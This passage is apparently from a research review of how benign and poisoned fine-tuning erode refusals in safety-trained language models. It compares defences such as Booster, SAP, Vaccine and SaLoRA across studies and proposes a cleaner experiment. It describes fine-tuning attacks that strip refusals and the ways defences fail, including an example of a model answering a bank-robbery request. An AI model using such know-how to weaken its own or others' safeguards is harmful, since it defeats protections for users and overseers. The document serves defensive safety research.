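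*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* tracked model weights throughout training. Its researchers defined a danger direction as the change in a model's weights after fine-tuning on harmful examples. They derived a safety direction similarly, from preference training that favoured safe answers. They then fine-tuned three models on 5,000 examples from either Alpaca or Dolly. In all six combinations of model and dataset, the weights moved steadily along the danger direction and hardly at all along the safety direction, while the models became less safe.

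Some of this shared movement may come from the training method. The harmful and benign runs both trained the model to reproduce written answers, whereas the safety run trained it on preferences.

Another of their experiments avoids this problem. The researchers scored each benign example by how far it would move the weights towards danger and away from safety. They then trained separate copies of Qwen3-8B on groups of 1,000 Dolly examples, from the highest scores to the lowest. The attack success rate was 71.3% for the riskiest group and 2.6% for the safest. Scoring by the danger direction alone separated the groups almost as well (68.4% and 3.8%), while the safety direction alone did much worse (27.1% and 6.2%). Neither the dataset nor the training method can explain the gap, since both were the same for every group, so harmful examples do carry information about which benign data cause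 damage.

However, that information is easy to miss. An earlier gradient-comparison method by He, Xia and Henderson ranked the same Dolly examples the wrong way round. The group it rated riskiest produced an attack success rate of 3.5%, and the group it rated safest produced 15.6%. The newer score works better partly because it corrects for update size, which would otherwise give short answers misleadingly high scores. It also measures gradients at weights where the model's safety is changing quickly. When the researchers measured them at other weights, the attack success rate for the group rated riskiest fell from 71.3% to 38.4%. This dependence on the choice of weights could be a problem for Booster, which flattens the harmful loss around the weights the provider releases, not around those the model reaches later.

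Springer and colleagues tested 100 Alpaca examples that He and colleagues had selected by gradient matching. Training all the weights of Llama-3.2-3B on these examples gave it a harmfulness score of 3.70 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.76 after training on 100 random Alpaca examples. With LoRA, the selected examples led to a slightly lower score than the random ones (1.18 against 1.31), so the effect also depends on which weights can change.

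Even when an update does overlap with safety directions, the overlap may not be specific to harm. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025), Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned safety-trained models on useful or harmful data. The share of the update that lay along the main directions of safety training was about the same for both. Updates along these directions had strong effects whether the data taught useful skills or harmful behaviour. A defence that blocked every change along them would therefore obstruct the user's task too.

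### Which benign datasets do damage

Huang and colleagues saw no fall in the harmful loss when they trained on SST2, but this doesn't necessarily conflict with the result on Alpaca. An SST2 answer is a single word, while an Alpaca answer is a full reply to an instruction, often in the same form as a harmful answer. Training a model to answer a request with a list of steps could also make it more likely to answer a harmful request that way, whereas training it to label a film review "positive" is much less likely to have that effect.

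Wu and colleagues' results on SST2 fit this explanation. Training on it barely changed Llama-2's harmful score, which went from 30.9% to 29.8%. Samsum, a set of dialogues to summarise, raised the score to 35.4%, while ChatDoctor, a set of medical conversations, lowered it to 27.3%. The form of the answers can't be the whole explanation, because BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, raised the score to 33.2%, about as much as Alpaca did. Most of these differences are within two standard errors.

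Differences between the starting models may also have contributed to the disagreement. Booster's experiment used a model that had just learned to refuse, whereas Wu and colleagues' model already gave unsafe answers to almost a third of harmful requests. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to train the same model on both datasets and track the harmful loss each time.

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made the largest comparison of benign datasets in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. The table shows the results for seven of the models. They trained each of these with LoRA on 1,600 examples from each dataset, using three random seeds.

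| Dataset | Versions that refused less, out of 21 | Typical change in compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (instructions) | 21 | Up 22 points |
| Dolly (instructions) | 18 | Up 22 points |
| Code-Alpaca (programming instructions) | 15 | Up 15 points |
| GSM8K (maths) | 3 | Within a few points |
| MedQA (medical exam questions) | 0 | Within a few points |

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused to explain how to rob a bank before fine-tuning and after training on GSM8K, but after training on Alpaca it began its answer with "Plan the heist". The three versions that refused less after training on GSM8K all came from one model, OLMo-2-13B, whose compliance rose by 23 to 35 points. With the same model and dataset, changing only the random seed typically changed compliance by 5 points, and in one case by 26.

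Training all the weights did more damage than LoRA. When Cao and colleagues fully fine-tuned two models on the three instruction datasets, compliance reached 41% to 84%.

Asif and Amiri report that training with LoRA on GSM8K substantially weakened safety in both Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B, whereas Cao and colleagues' versions of the Llama model complied with no more than 1.4% of harmful requests after training on the same dataset. Differences in training settings or judging could explain the disagreement. In Springer and colleagues' tests, 100 maths problems did more damage than 100 random Alpaca examples to Qwen3-1.7B (3.42 against 2.92 on the five-point scale), but less to Llama-3.2-3B (1.38 against 1.76).

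*DataRx* (2026) challenges an earlier finding that users who train a model for a specific task are unlikely to make it harmful by accident. It suggests that earlier studies may have underestimated the risk because they used low learning rates and models with strong initial safety. But weak initial safety was not enough to cause damage in Cao and colleagues' experiments. Ministral-8B complied with 24.3% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, and with 21.9% to 28.1% after training on maths or medical questions.

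*Safety Offset Learning* suggests that benign training can do harm by shifting a model from refusal to compliance, whatever the subject matter. In its experiments, harmless instructions were rewritten to make an aligned model more likely to refuse them, then paired with the original helpful answers. Training on these pairs made models comply with more harmful requests. The effect required a large enough shift from refusal to compliance, and it disappeared if the model could learn a narrow rule based on surface features. Maths problems may do little damage because they look so alike that a model can learn such a rule without becoming more compliant in general, which it can't do with a varied instruction set.

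If benign updates move the model in a harmful direction, a defence that resists harmful learning is most likely to be useful on varied instruction data. But the tests of Booster, BECON and Antibody on clean data used SST2 or GSM8K, and fine-tuning on these datasets often does little damage.

### Damage from examples that avoid the harmful direction

If overlap with the harmful gradient caused most of the damage, leaving out the overlapping examples should prevent most of it. Guo and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They ranked Alpaca examples by the cosine between each example's gradient and the gradient of a harmful dataset, then trained all the model's weights on the 100 lowest-ranked examples. They repeated the experiment on two versions of the model that had received extra safety training, one with 256 safety examples and the other with 10,000. The table shows attack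 success rates in per cent.

| Starting model | Before | After 100 random examples | After 100 low-overlap examples | Damage avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 6.2 | 76.2 | 52.7 | 34% |
| 256 extra safety examples | 0 | 83.0 | 54.2 | 35% |
| 10,000 extra safety examples | 0 | 63.4 | 54.6 | 14% |

Avoiding the harmful direction prevented between a seventh and about a third of the damage. Guo and colleagues say that the highest-ranked examples damaged safety to a comparable degree. They also ranked examples with a method for finding benign outliers, and its low-ranked examples did more damage than random ones to the model with 10,000 extra safety examples (70.6% against 63.4%).

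The low-overlap examples may still have overlapped slightly with the harmful gradient, or the overlap may have grown as training changed the model. But a defence that blocked only the initial overlap would probably have failed to prevent most of the damage.

The highest attack success rate in any of Guo and colleagues' experiments was 85.7%, again after 100 Alpaca examples. Dolly and a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave similar results. But the training was harsh enough that 100 examples also lowered the original Llama model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0%. When they used LoRA instead, the MMLU score was 68.2% and the attack success rate was only 2.4%. The attack success rate reached 44.8% after 5,000 examples, so LoRA delayed the damage but did not prevent it.

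To find where the damage occurred, the researchers measured how sharply the model's refusals respond to small changes in its weights. For each of 100 harmful requests, they calculated the gradient g of the refusal's log probability. They then averaged the matrices ggᵀ and took the largest eigenvalue as the curvature in the most sensitive direction. After training on 100 benign examples, the curvature for refusals in one part of the last layer was 11.2 times its earlier value, compared with 1.2 times for answers to science questions.

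Guo and colleagues conclude that benign training makes the link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it fragile near the model's output. But the curvature they measure also tends to rise when refusals become less likely, because unlikely answers produce larger gradients. Some of the increase may therefore result from the lost refusals rather than cause them. This effect would not explain why curvature fell in the middle layers, so where the curvature changed is still informative.

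They also copied activations from the safe model into the damaged one. Copying the last layer's output restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing over complying. This does little to locate the damage, because almost nothing follows the last layer except the step that turns its output into word probabilities. Copying that output should restore refusals wherever the damage occurred. Copying from earlier layers restored less, which is more informative because it suggests that later layers contribute to the damage.

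Further training easily restored refusals. After fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to zero, and after 5,000 benign examples, 50 were enough. Even without more training, starting each answer with an apology lowered the rate from 85.7% to 34.9% in one model and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another. The models had evidently kept much of their ability to refuse. Guo and colleagues found that general abilities mostly survived the repair, but a fuller test would also check whether the repaired models refused harmless requests.

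These results favour protecting refusals over resisting harmful learning. Booster makes the harmful gradient less effective, but the low-overlap examples did most of their damage without following that gradient closely. Erasing harmful knowledge could still help, since a model can't write a harmful answer without the knowledge it requires. But the erasure would have to be thorough, and RepNoise appears to leave much of that knowledge in place.

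### A gradient that turns during training

Guo and colleagues ranked examples by gradients measured before training began. Springer and colleagues' theorem describes how an update that looks safe at that point can become dangerous later. It gives a minimum for how far the weights drift along the directions on which refusals depend:

‖F^(1/2) P(w(t) − w(0))‖ ≥ (γ/2)t² − εt − O(t³)

Here t is training time, roughly the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. P keeps only the part of the movement along the sensitive directions, and F^(1/2) gives more weight to movements that affect refusals more. The first gradient's component along the sensitive directions is at most ε. The curvature of the benign loss turns later gradients towards those directions, with a strength of at least γ. O(t³) is an error that grows no faster than t³.

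The drift grows at least as fast as the square of the training time t, minus a small allowance for the first gradient and an error that matters less when t is small. The proof in the appendix also multiplies ε by the square root of the largest curvature, so the simpler formula is guaranteed only if that curvature is at most 1.

With γ = 0.2 and ε = 0.01, the minimum drift is 0.1t² − 0.01t, ignoring the cubic error. This is zero at t = 0.1 and 0.09 at t = 1.

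A model with two weights, x and y, can produce exactly these numbers. Suppose both start at zero, refusals depend only on y, and the benign loss is

b = −x + 0.01y − 0.2xy

The gradient of the loss is (−1 − 0.2y, 0.01 − 0.2x), which starts at (−1, 0.01), so training at first increases x and barely changes y. But as x grows, the final term of the loss makes a higher y increasingly useful for the benign task.

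| Training time t | Gradient along y | Approximate drift in y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.01 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.09 | 0.02 |
| 1 | −0.19 | 0.09 |

A guard that checks only the first gradient would measure a component along y equal to 1% of the gradient's length, and would allow the training. Subtracting that initial component from every update wouldn't help either. It would increase the drift at t = 1 from 0.09 to 0.10, because the initial component pushes y in the opposite direction to the drift. By t = 1, the gradient's component along y is 19 times as large as at the start and points in the opposite direction.

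A guard that recalculated the gradient at every step and removed its y component would keep y at zero. Projection methods applied throughout training can do something similar if they have identified the right directions. The theorem is therefore a stronger argument against one-off checks than against existing defences in general.

The cubic error makes little difference in this case, since the exact drift at t = 1 is 0.0903. In a real model, the size of this error is unknown. If it reached 0.09 at t = 1, the theorem would no longer guarantee any drift there.

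Springer and colleagues' published proof supports the drift but not their law that damage grows as t⁴. They obtain the law by squaring the drift, but their estimate of the damage leaves out an error that can grow as t³. When t is small, t³ is larger than t⁴, so the error could be larger than the damage they are trying to establish.

They also did not measure γ in a real model, because doing so would take too much computation. They calculated how much of each finished update lay along the sensitive directions, weighted by curvature. When they trained all the weights, this score separated most of the harmful datasets from the benign ones. It did not clearly flag the 100 Alpaca examples that He and colleagues had selected, although these did a lot of damage, and it did not work reliably with LoRA. A high score could also result either from an update that turned towards the sensitive directions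 during training or from one that pointed that way from the start.

Evidence on timing is mixed. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Qwen3-8B's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 while the weights covered most of their distance along the danger direction, then dropped below 1. This fits a stable period followed by rapid failure. However, the weights moved fastest along the danger direction at the start, whereas in the theorem the drift starts slowly and speeds up. The danger direction and Springer and colleagues' sensitive directions may not be the same.

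Cao and colleagues saw damage much earlier. In runs that ended with weaker refusals, compliance typically rose by 9 points in the first 25 training steps and by 22 points over all 200. These runs had no long safe period, though the turning that Springer and colleagues describe could have happened within the first 25 steps.

If the gradient does turn in this way, Booster's simulated harmful step prepares the model for the wrong part of training. Booster simulates a single step along the harmful gradient, starting from weights close to those the provider releases, whereas the dangerous part of a benign run may come later, from different weights and in a direction set by the user's task.

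### What the models still recognise

A model could stop refusing because it no longer distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, or because it still distinguishes them but responds differently. To find out which, Cao and colleagues trained classifier probes on each model before fine-tuning to detect harmful requests. They then applied these probes, unchanged, to all 138 fine-tuned versions.

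The activations were read at the last token of the request and at the last token of the chat template, the standard text that follows each request and prompts the model to begin its answer. The table shows how much of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests remained after fine-tuning, as a median share.

| Where the probe reads | Versions that refused less | Versions that kept refusing |
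|---|---|---|
| End of the request | 103% | 101% |
| Just before the answer | 38% | 87% |

At the end of the request, the probes worked as well as before in every version, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. Just before the answer, they typically missed 39% of harmful requests in the versions that refused less. All the errors were harmful requests classified as harmless, because the model's representations of harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side while those of harmless requests had not moved. The shift was largest for requests that the model went on to answer.

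Fine-tuning teaches the model how to begin its answers, so some change just before the answer is normal. As a check, Cao and colleagues trained another probe to tell long requests from short ones. It also lost accuracy at this point, but its losses correlated much less with the loss of refusals. Training new harmfulness probes on the fine-tuned models recovered part of the separation, raising the median from 38% to 67%, so benign training had rearranged some of the information and weakened some of it.

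The near-perfect results at the end of the request depend partly on the test questions. On requests from unfamiliar sources, the probes were less accurate even before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, in the versions that refused less, the probes kept 84% of their original separation at the end of the request and 46% just before the answer. Recognition therefore weakened somewhat, but less than the signal just before the answer.

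These results support Guo and colleagues' view that benign training disturbs the step between recognising a harmful request and refusing it, but they don't support placing the damage only in the last layers. The versions that refused less began to differ from the others between 30% and 69% of the way through the model, and in five of the eight models they differed visibly by the halfway point. This weakens the case against defences that protect the middle layers, although it doesn't show that those defences work on benign data.

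Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern after harmful fine-tuning, using a classifier that also read the activations just before the answer. Benign and harmful training may therefore weaken the same final step, even when their gradients differ at the start. That would explain how a benign update can overlap with SAP's safety direction, which includes the loss on refusals, without teaching the model much about harmful answers.

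A defence that erases harmful content could make a loss of refusals less dangerous if it removes the model's ability to write harmful answers. But it would make matters worse if it removed the ability to recognise harmful requests, because the model needs that ability to refuse, and benign training mostly leaves it intact. Booster slows the learning of harmful answers, but nothing in its objective directly keeps harmful requests from drifting towards the harmless side just before the answer.

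A provider could try to prevent that drift by penalising any change in the original probe's reading during fine-tuning. The provider would need harmful requests to do this, but no harmful answers. Cao and colleagues don't claim that the drift causes the loss of refusals, so trying this would also test whether it does.

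## What head-to-head tests on benign and poisoned data show

Harmful scores from different papers aren't comparable, so the fairest evidence comes from studies that ran several defences on the same data with the same judge. In most of these studies, the benign data did too little damage to show whether a defence had lost its signal. The most informative results suggest that defences don't generally lose their signal on benign data. SAP reduced harm on benign Alpaca by about as much as its results on poisoned data would predict, and a defence called CRL helped on benign data but not against deliberate attacks.

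### Seven defences on benign Alpaca

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on benign Alpaca examples, using SAP and six other defences. One of the six, SAFT, is a filter that they set to remove 30% of the training data. The table gives averages across the three models. BLEURT measures how closely a model's answers resemble the reference answers, so higher scores are better.

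| Method | Harmful score (%) | Change from untouched models (points) | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched models | 32.5 | | 0.456 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 37.4 | +4.9 | 0.516 |
| SAFT | 33.6 | +1.1 | 0.495 |
| SaLoRA | 30.6 | −1.9 | 0.503 |
| Vaccine | 29.2 | −3.3 | 0.489 |
| Booster | 27.6 | −4.9 | 0.501 |
| SafeInstr | 26.2 | −6.3 | 0.511 |
| Lisa | 25.9 | −6.6 | 0.501 |
| SAP | 23.1 | −9.4 | 0.519 |

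With every defence except SAFT, the models ended up safer than they were before fine-tuning, so most of these defences must have done more than block damage. SafeInstr, Lisa and SAP all use the provider's refusals during fine-tuning, which probably gave the models some extra safety training. The results on ChatDoctor support this. Plain fine-tuning on those medical conversations lowered Llama2-7B's harmful score to 27.3%, but Lisa lowered it to 23.4% and SAP to 20.8%.

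Booster's result appears to contradict the missing-signal explanation, because Booster relies on harmful examples yet finished 9.8 points below plain fine-tuning on benign data. However, Wu and colleagues applied Booster and Vaccine during fine-tuning on the user's task, although both are alignment-stage defences. They report each defence's strength (λ = 20 for Booster, ρ = 2 for Vaccine) but not what data replaced the usual alignment set.

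The choice of data matters most for Vaccine. If it perturbed the embeddings while training only on Alpaca, its objective contained no refusal loss and amounted to generic robustness training. Vaccine may also have slowed learning, since its models improved BLEURT only about 55% as much as plain fine-tuning did. Slower learning could explain a smaller rise in the harmful score, but not a fall below the untouched models' score, so the training may have included some safety data. Unless we know which data it used, we can't tell what signal produced the result.

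Wu and colleagues seem to have adapted SaLoRA too, since they say it can be used only with LoRA but also report a SaLoRA score for a fully fine-tuned model.

SAFT prevented about three quarters of the average rise in the harmful score, which is surprising for a filter on benign data. But its threshold removed 30% of the examples whether or not any were harmful. SAFT may have removed some of the riskier benign examples, as DataShield does deliberately, or training on fewer examples may simply have done less damage. Removing a random 30% instead would show which explanation is right.

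Comparing SAP with SafeInstr gives a rough check on whether harmful examples help. SafeInstr added refusal examples equal to 3% of the training data, or about 60 for a set of 2,000, while SAP used its 50 pairs of refusals and harmful answers. SAP's harmful score was lower than SafeInstr's by 6.3 points on Llama2-7B, 2.3 on Vicuna-7B and 0.8 on Qwen2.5-7B. The harmful answers may explain part of this advantage, but SAP also uses its refusals differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the harmful answers.

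### Comparing gains on benign and poisoned data

Wu and colleagues repeated the Llama-2 experiment with harmful examples making up 5%, 15% or 25% of the Alpaca set. A defence's gain is the harmful score after plain fine-tuning minus the score with the defence. The first row of the table shows how many percentage points plain fine-tuning added to the untouched model's score of 30.9%, and the other rows show each defence's gain in percentage points.

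| | Benign | 5% harmful | 15% harmful | 25% harmful | Average, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage from plain fine-tuning | 2.2 | 6.5 | 12.9 | 16.5 | 12.0 |
| Gain from SAP | 10.5 | 11.9 | 15.6 | 18.3 | 15.3 |
| Gain from SafeInstr | 4.2 | 9.7 | 11.9 | 15.2 | 12.3 |
| Gain from SaLoRA | 3.9 | 6.1 | 8.8 | 9.3 | 8.1 |
| Gain from SAFT | 2.0 | 3.3 | 7.6 | 9.8 | 6.9 |
| Gain from Lisa | 7.7 | 4.6 | 6.6 | 8.0 | 6.4 |

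Four of the five defences gained less on benign data than on poisoned data. SaLoRA, for example, gained 3.9 points on the benign set and an average of 8.1 on the poisoned ones. The benign set also did much less damage, which left less for a defence to prevent, so the smaller gains may not mean a weaker signal. The 2.2-point rise on the benign set is about one standard error with 1,000 test requests, so the benign data may have done no damage.

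The share of damage prevented, R, is not informative when the damage is this small. SAP left the model safer than it started, so its R would be 4.8 on the benign set and 1.3 on the poisoned sets. The 4.8 comes mostly from dividing by a number close to zero.

The three poisoned sets allow a better comparison. For most of the defences, the gain grew fairly steadily with the damage, so a straight line through the three poisoned results predicts the gain when the damage is only 2.2 points. A defence that lost its signal on benign data should fall well below that prediction.

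| Defence | Predicted gain on benign data | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|
| SAP | 9.1 | 10.5 |
| SafeInstr | 7.1 | 4.2 |
| SaLoRA | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| SAFT | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Lisa | 3.1 | 7.7 |

Three defences did better than predicted and two did worse. Each gain has a standard error of about two points, and extending a line beyond its data adds more uncertainty. Only Lisa's difference is therefore large enough to stand out, and Lisa did better than predicted. This rough calculation gives no sign that these defences lost their signal on benign data.

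The poisoned comparison leaves out Vaccine and Booster, the defences most in question, so we can learn little about them from this result. Of the five defences compared, only SAP computes its safety signal from harmful answers, and it does so throughout fine-tuning. The result therefore fits the earlier mathematical argument that benign user data leave SAP's signal intact, but it doesn't show whether protection built in before fine-tuning carries over to benign data.

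Adding SAP to SafeInstr lowered the average harmful score on poisoned data from 30.6% to 25.3%, so SAP contributed something that SafeInstr's refusals did not. Testing the same combination on a benign dataset that weakens safety would show whether SAP also adds protection when the user's data contain no harmful examples.

### SaLoRA in an independent test

Li and colleagues, who did not design SaLoRA, included it in the experiment on 5,000 benign Alpaca examples described earlier. They then repeated the test with 250 harmful examples (5%) in the set.

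| Refusal rate (%) | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 82 | 100 |
| Benign data, ordinary LoRA | 95 | 99 |
| Benign data, SaLoRA | 99 | 99 |
| 5% harmful data, ordinary LoRA | 4 | 6 |
| 5% harmful data, SaLoRA | 16 | 12 |

Li and colleagues conclude that SaLoRA is better suited to preserving safety during benign fine-tuning than to resisting strong attacks. Its weakness against strong attacks is well supported, since with harmful data in the set, SaLoRA reduced attack success only from 96% to 84% on Llama and from 94% to 88% on Qwen. The claim about benign fine-tuning has little support, because ordinary LoRA did no real damage on the benign set. SaLoRA's advantage there was four answers out of 100 on one model and none on the other. A test with harmless requests would show whether the Llama model had become too cautious.

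The poisoned results differ sharply from those of Wu and colleagues. With the same 5% share of harmful data mixed into Alpaca, SaLoRA prevented 94% of the damage in their test, but 15% on Llama and 6% on Qwen in the newer one. The severity of the attacks probably explains much of this gap. Plain fine-tuning raised the harmful score by 6.5 points in Wu and colleagues' test, but raised attack success by 78 and 94 points in the newer one. The models and the methods of judging answers also differed. A defence's R on poisoned data therefore depends heavily on how strong the attack is, and a mild benign run should not be compared with an attack that destroys nearly all refusals.

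Benign data can severely damage these two models. In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained all the weights on ten everyday questions, about topics such as building a birdhouse. They trained in two stages, with different answers to the same questions in each. Llama's refusal rate on 50 harmful requests fell from 74% to 6%, and Qwen's from 100% to 22%. A LoRA version that did similar damage would be a much harder test for SaLoRA than one epoch on Alpaca.

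### Clean-data results for alignment-stage defences

The T-Vaccine and Booster papers both compare several alignment-stage defences on clean and poisoned SST2. *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (Ham, Choi and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison on GSM8K maths problems and adds LDIFS, which limits how far fine-tuning can change a model's internal features. The paper proposes training an unaligned model on the user's data and refusals together, guided by a second, safety-trained model. The table gives harmful scores in per cent for fine-tuning sets with no harmful data (clean) and with 10% harmful data.

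| Method | T-Vaccine paper, clean | T-Vaccine paper, 10% | Booster paper, clean | Booster paper, 10% | GSM8K, clean | GSM8K, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 1.0 | 30.9 | 1.3 | 33.7 | 2.2 | 16.2 |
| RepNoise | 1.8 | 26.6 | 1.2 | 32.1 | 2.7 | 29.9 |
| Vaccine | 1.2 | 23.8 | 1.3 | 28.3 | 1.3 | 5.4 |
| T-Vaccine | 0.8 | 15.0 | | | | |
| TAR | 0.4 | 19.2 | | | | |
| Booster | | | 1.9 | 8.3 | 2.3 | 5.9 |
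| Lisa | | | 0.9 | 23.7 | 1.4 | 5.3 |
| SafeInstr | | | | | 1.0 | 6.4 |
| LDIFS | | | | | 1.0 | 4.1 |
| Antidote | | | | | 4.5 | 21.4 |

The best defences lowered harmful scores by ten to twenty-five points on poisoned data, while on clean data most defences scored within about a point of plain fine-tuning. This fits the missing-signal explanation, but plain fine-tuning on clean data produced harmful scores of only 1% or 2%, so there was almost no harm to prevent.

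The differences between defences on clean data rest on very few harmful answers. Liu and colleagues' scores are consistent with a test of 501 requests. If so, their defended models each gave between two and nine harmful answers. Huang and colleagues used 1,000 requests, and in their Booster comparison the number of harmful answers on clean data ranged from nine for Lisa to 19 for Booster.

The amount of ordinary safety training can matter more than the choice of defence. Ham and colleagues aligned models on 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 examples, then fine-tuned them on clean GSM8K with no defence, and got harmful scores of 4.9%, 3.3% and 2.2%. This 2.7-point range is wider than the gap between plain fine-tuning and any of the existing defences they tested on clean data. When 10% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, increasing the alignment set from 1,000 to 10,000 examples lowered the score from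 48.1% to 16.2%. If two defences start from models with different amounts of safety training, a comparison of their final scores partly measures that difference.

Some defences scored well on harmfulness, but the models learned much less of the user's task. After clean fine-tuning in the same study, maths accuracy was 22.9% with Vaccine and 18.0% with LDIFS, compared with 41.1% for plain fine-tuning. SafeInstr had a harmful score as low as LDIFS's and reached 44.4% accuracy, so low harm didn't require poor learning. Vaccine's 0.9-point advantage on clean data may have come from weaker fine-tuning rather than stronger refusals.

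Results can also change noticeably between runs. For the same setting (1,000 GSM8K examples, 10% harmful), Ham and colleagues report Antidote's harmful score as 21.4% with a spread of 0.2 in one table and 12.9% with a spread of 7.6 in another. They also repeated the clean runs after filtering the data with a version of Llama Guard. The data contained nothing harmful to remove, but Antidote's score fell from 4.5% to 1.2% and Booster's from 2.3% to 1.3%. The filter may have wrongly removed a few maths problems, but there is no obvious reason why that would make the models safer. Differences of one or two points on clean data are too small to interpret.

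### Benign training chosen to do damage

*TamperBench* searches for damaging training settings to avoid runs on benign data that do no harm. It tries 40 settings for each attack and reports the one that makes the model most harmful, among those that lower its score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%. Two of the nine attacks use only benign data, one training all the weights and the other using LoRA.

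In these tests, undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached an average harmfulness of 0.35 on the benign attacks and 0.85 on the malicious ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. With CRL, a defence applied before the user's data arrive, the same model scored 0.26 and 0.85. CRL builds on an earlier method that disrupts the internal activity behind harmful answers. If both versions of the model started near zero, CRL prevented about a quarter of the increase in harmfulness from benign data and none of it from malicious data.

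The missing-signal explanation predicts the opposite result, with the defence helping more on malicious data than on benign data. A shared direction or a shared mechanism behind harmful answers fits the benign result better, because a defence aimed at harmful content apparently helped when the training data had none. But the test covered only one defended model, and each score comes from the worst of 40 runs, so a single unusual run could skew it. The malicious attacks were also so strong that they could have hidden a real but limited benefit.

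Booster's results depend heavily on the strength of the attack. Under full-strength malicious attacks, average harmfulness with Booster was within 0.04 of the undefended model's on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. *TamperBench* then tested a weaker attack with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. With tuned settings, Booster reduced harmfulness after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B. Comparing benign and malicious results is therefore fair only if the two kinds of training do similar damage.

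*TamperBench* also shows why safety scores need to be read alongside ability scores. Before any attack, T-Vaccine and a defence called CTRL reduced the Llama models' scores on the knowledge test from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09. TAR reduced the worst-case harmfulness of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.12, but it also lowered the model's score on the same test from 0.45 to about 0.18. Part of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

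### Who ran the tests

Four of the six comparisons come from researchers proposing their own defence, and in all four the new method had the lowest average harmful score. This can happen without any unfairness, because designers know their own method best and usually run competing methods with default settings, as Wu and colleagues did, even when the models or data have changed.

Other groups report less favourable results. In its designers' tests, Booster beat plain fine-tuning at every harmful share from 5% to 20%. Ham and colleagues also found a benefit at 10%, but at 30% Booster's harmful score was 65.1%, worse than the 57.3% of plain fine-tuning. The 30% share is above the range Booster's designers tested, so the two sets of results don't directly conflict. Ham and colleagues also found that RepNoise did worse than plain fine-tuning at every share, including zero.

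This advantage holds mostly on poisoned data. On clean SST2, Booster had the highest harmful score in Huang and colleagues' own table. They designed Booster to resist harmful examples and had no particular reason to look for a benign dataset that would test it.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A better test would start with a benign dataset known to weaken refusals. Alpaca or Dolly would be suitable if researchers trained all the weights and first confirmed that plain fine-tuning raised the harmful score by, say, 20 points. They would then add harmful examples to a dataset that does almost no damage by itself, such as SST2, until plain fine-tuning raised the score by the same amount. The damage would come entirely from benign data in the first set and almost entirely from harmful examples in the second. Because the total damage would be equal, R could be compared directly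 across the two sets.

The researchers would compare five versions of one model:

- ordinary refusal training, then plain fine-tuning
- Booster, then plain fine-tuning
- ordinary refusal training, then SAP with refusals and harmful answers
- ordinary refusal training, then SAP with refusals only
- ordinary refusal training, then a defence that protects refusals directly, such as RefusalGuard

Every version would use the same refusal examples, so the first two would differ only in Booster's use of harmful examples. Researchers would measure each model's harmful score before and after fine-tuning, along with its accuracy on the user's task and how often it refused harmless requests.

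Suppose Booster limited the rise in the score to 5 points on the poisoned set. If the score still rose by 20 points on the benign set, the same as without Booster, then Booster's harmful examples would have protected the model only against harmful data. The missing-signal and different-route explanations both predict this. If the score rose by only 10 points on the benign set, the harmful examples would have prevented half the damage from benign data, which would support a shared direction or a shared mechanism.

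If RefusalGuard protected the model on both sets while Booster failed on the benign one, that would favour the different-route explanation over the missing-signal one. Comparing the two SAP versions would extend the earlier deletion test to both sets. If removing the harmful answers weakened SAP's protection on the poisoned set but not on the benign one, refusals alone would be enough for benign data. If it weakened protection on both sets, the harmful answers would be adding something on benign data that refusals could not.

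One run of each version would not be enough, because changing only the random seed typically moved compliance by 5 points in Cao and colleagues' experiments. If we treat that as the standard deviation, five runs per version would give the difference between two averages a standard error of about 3 points, small enough to detect a 10-point effect. Testing five versions on two datasets with five seeds each would take 50 fine-tuning runs, slightly more than the 40 that *TamperBench* uses for a single model and attack.
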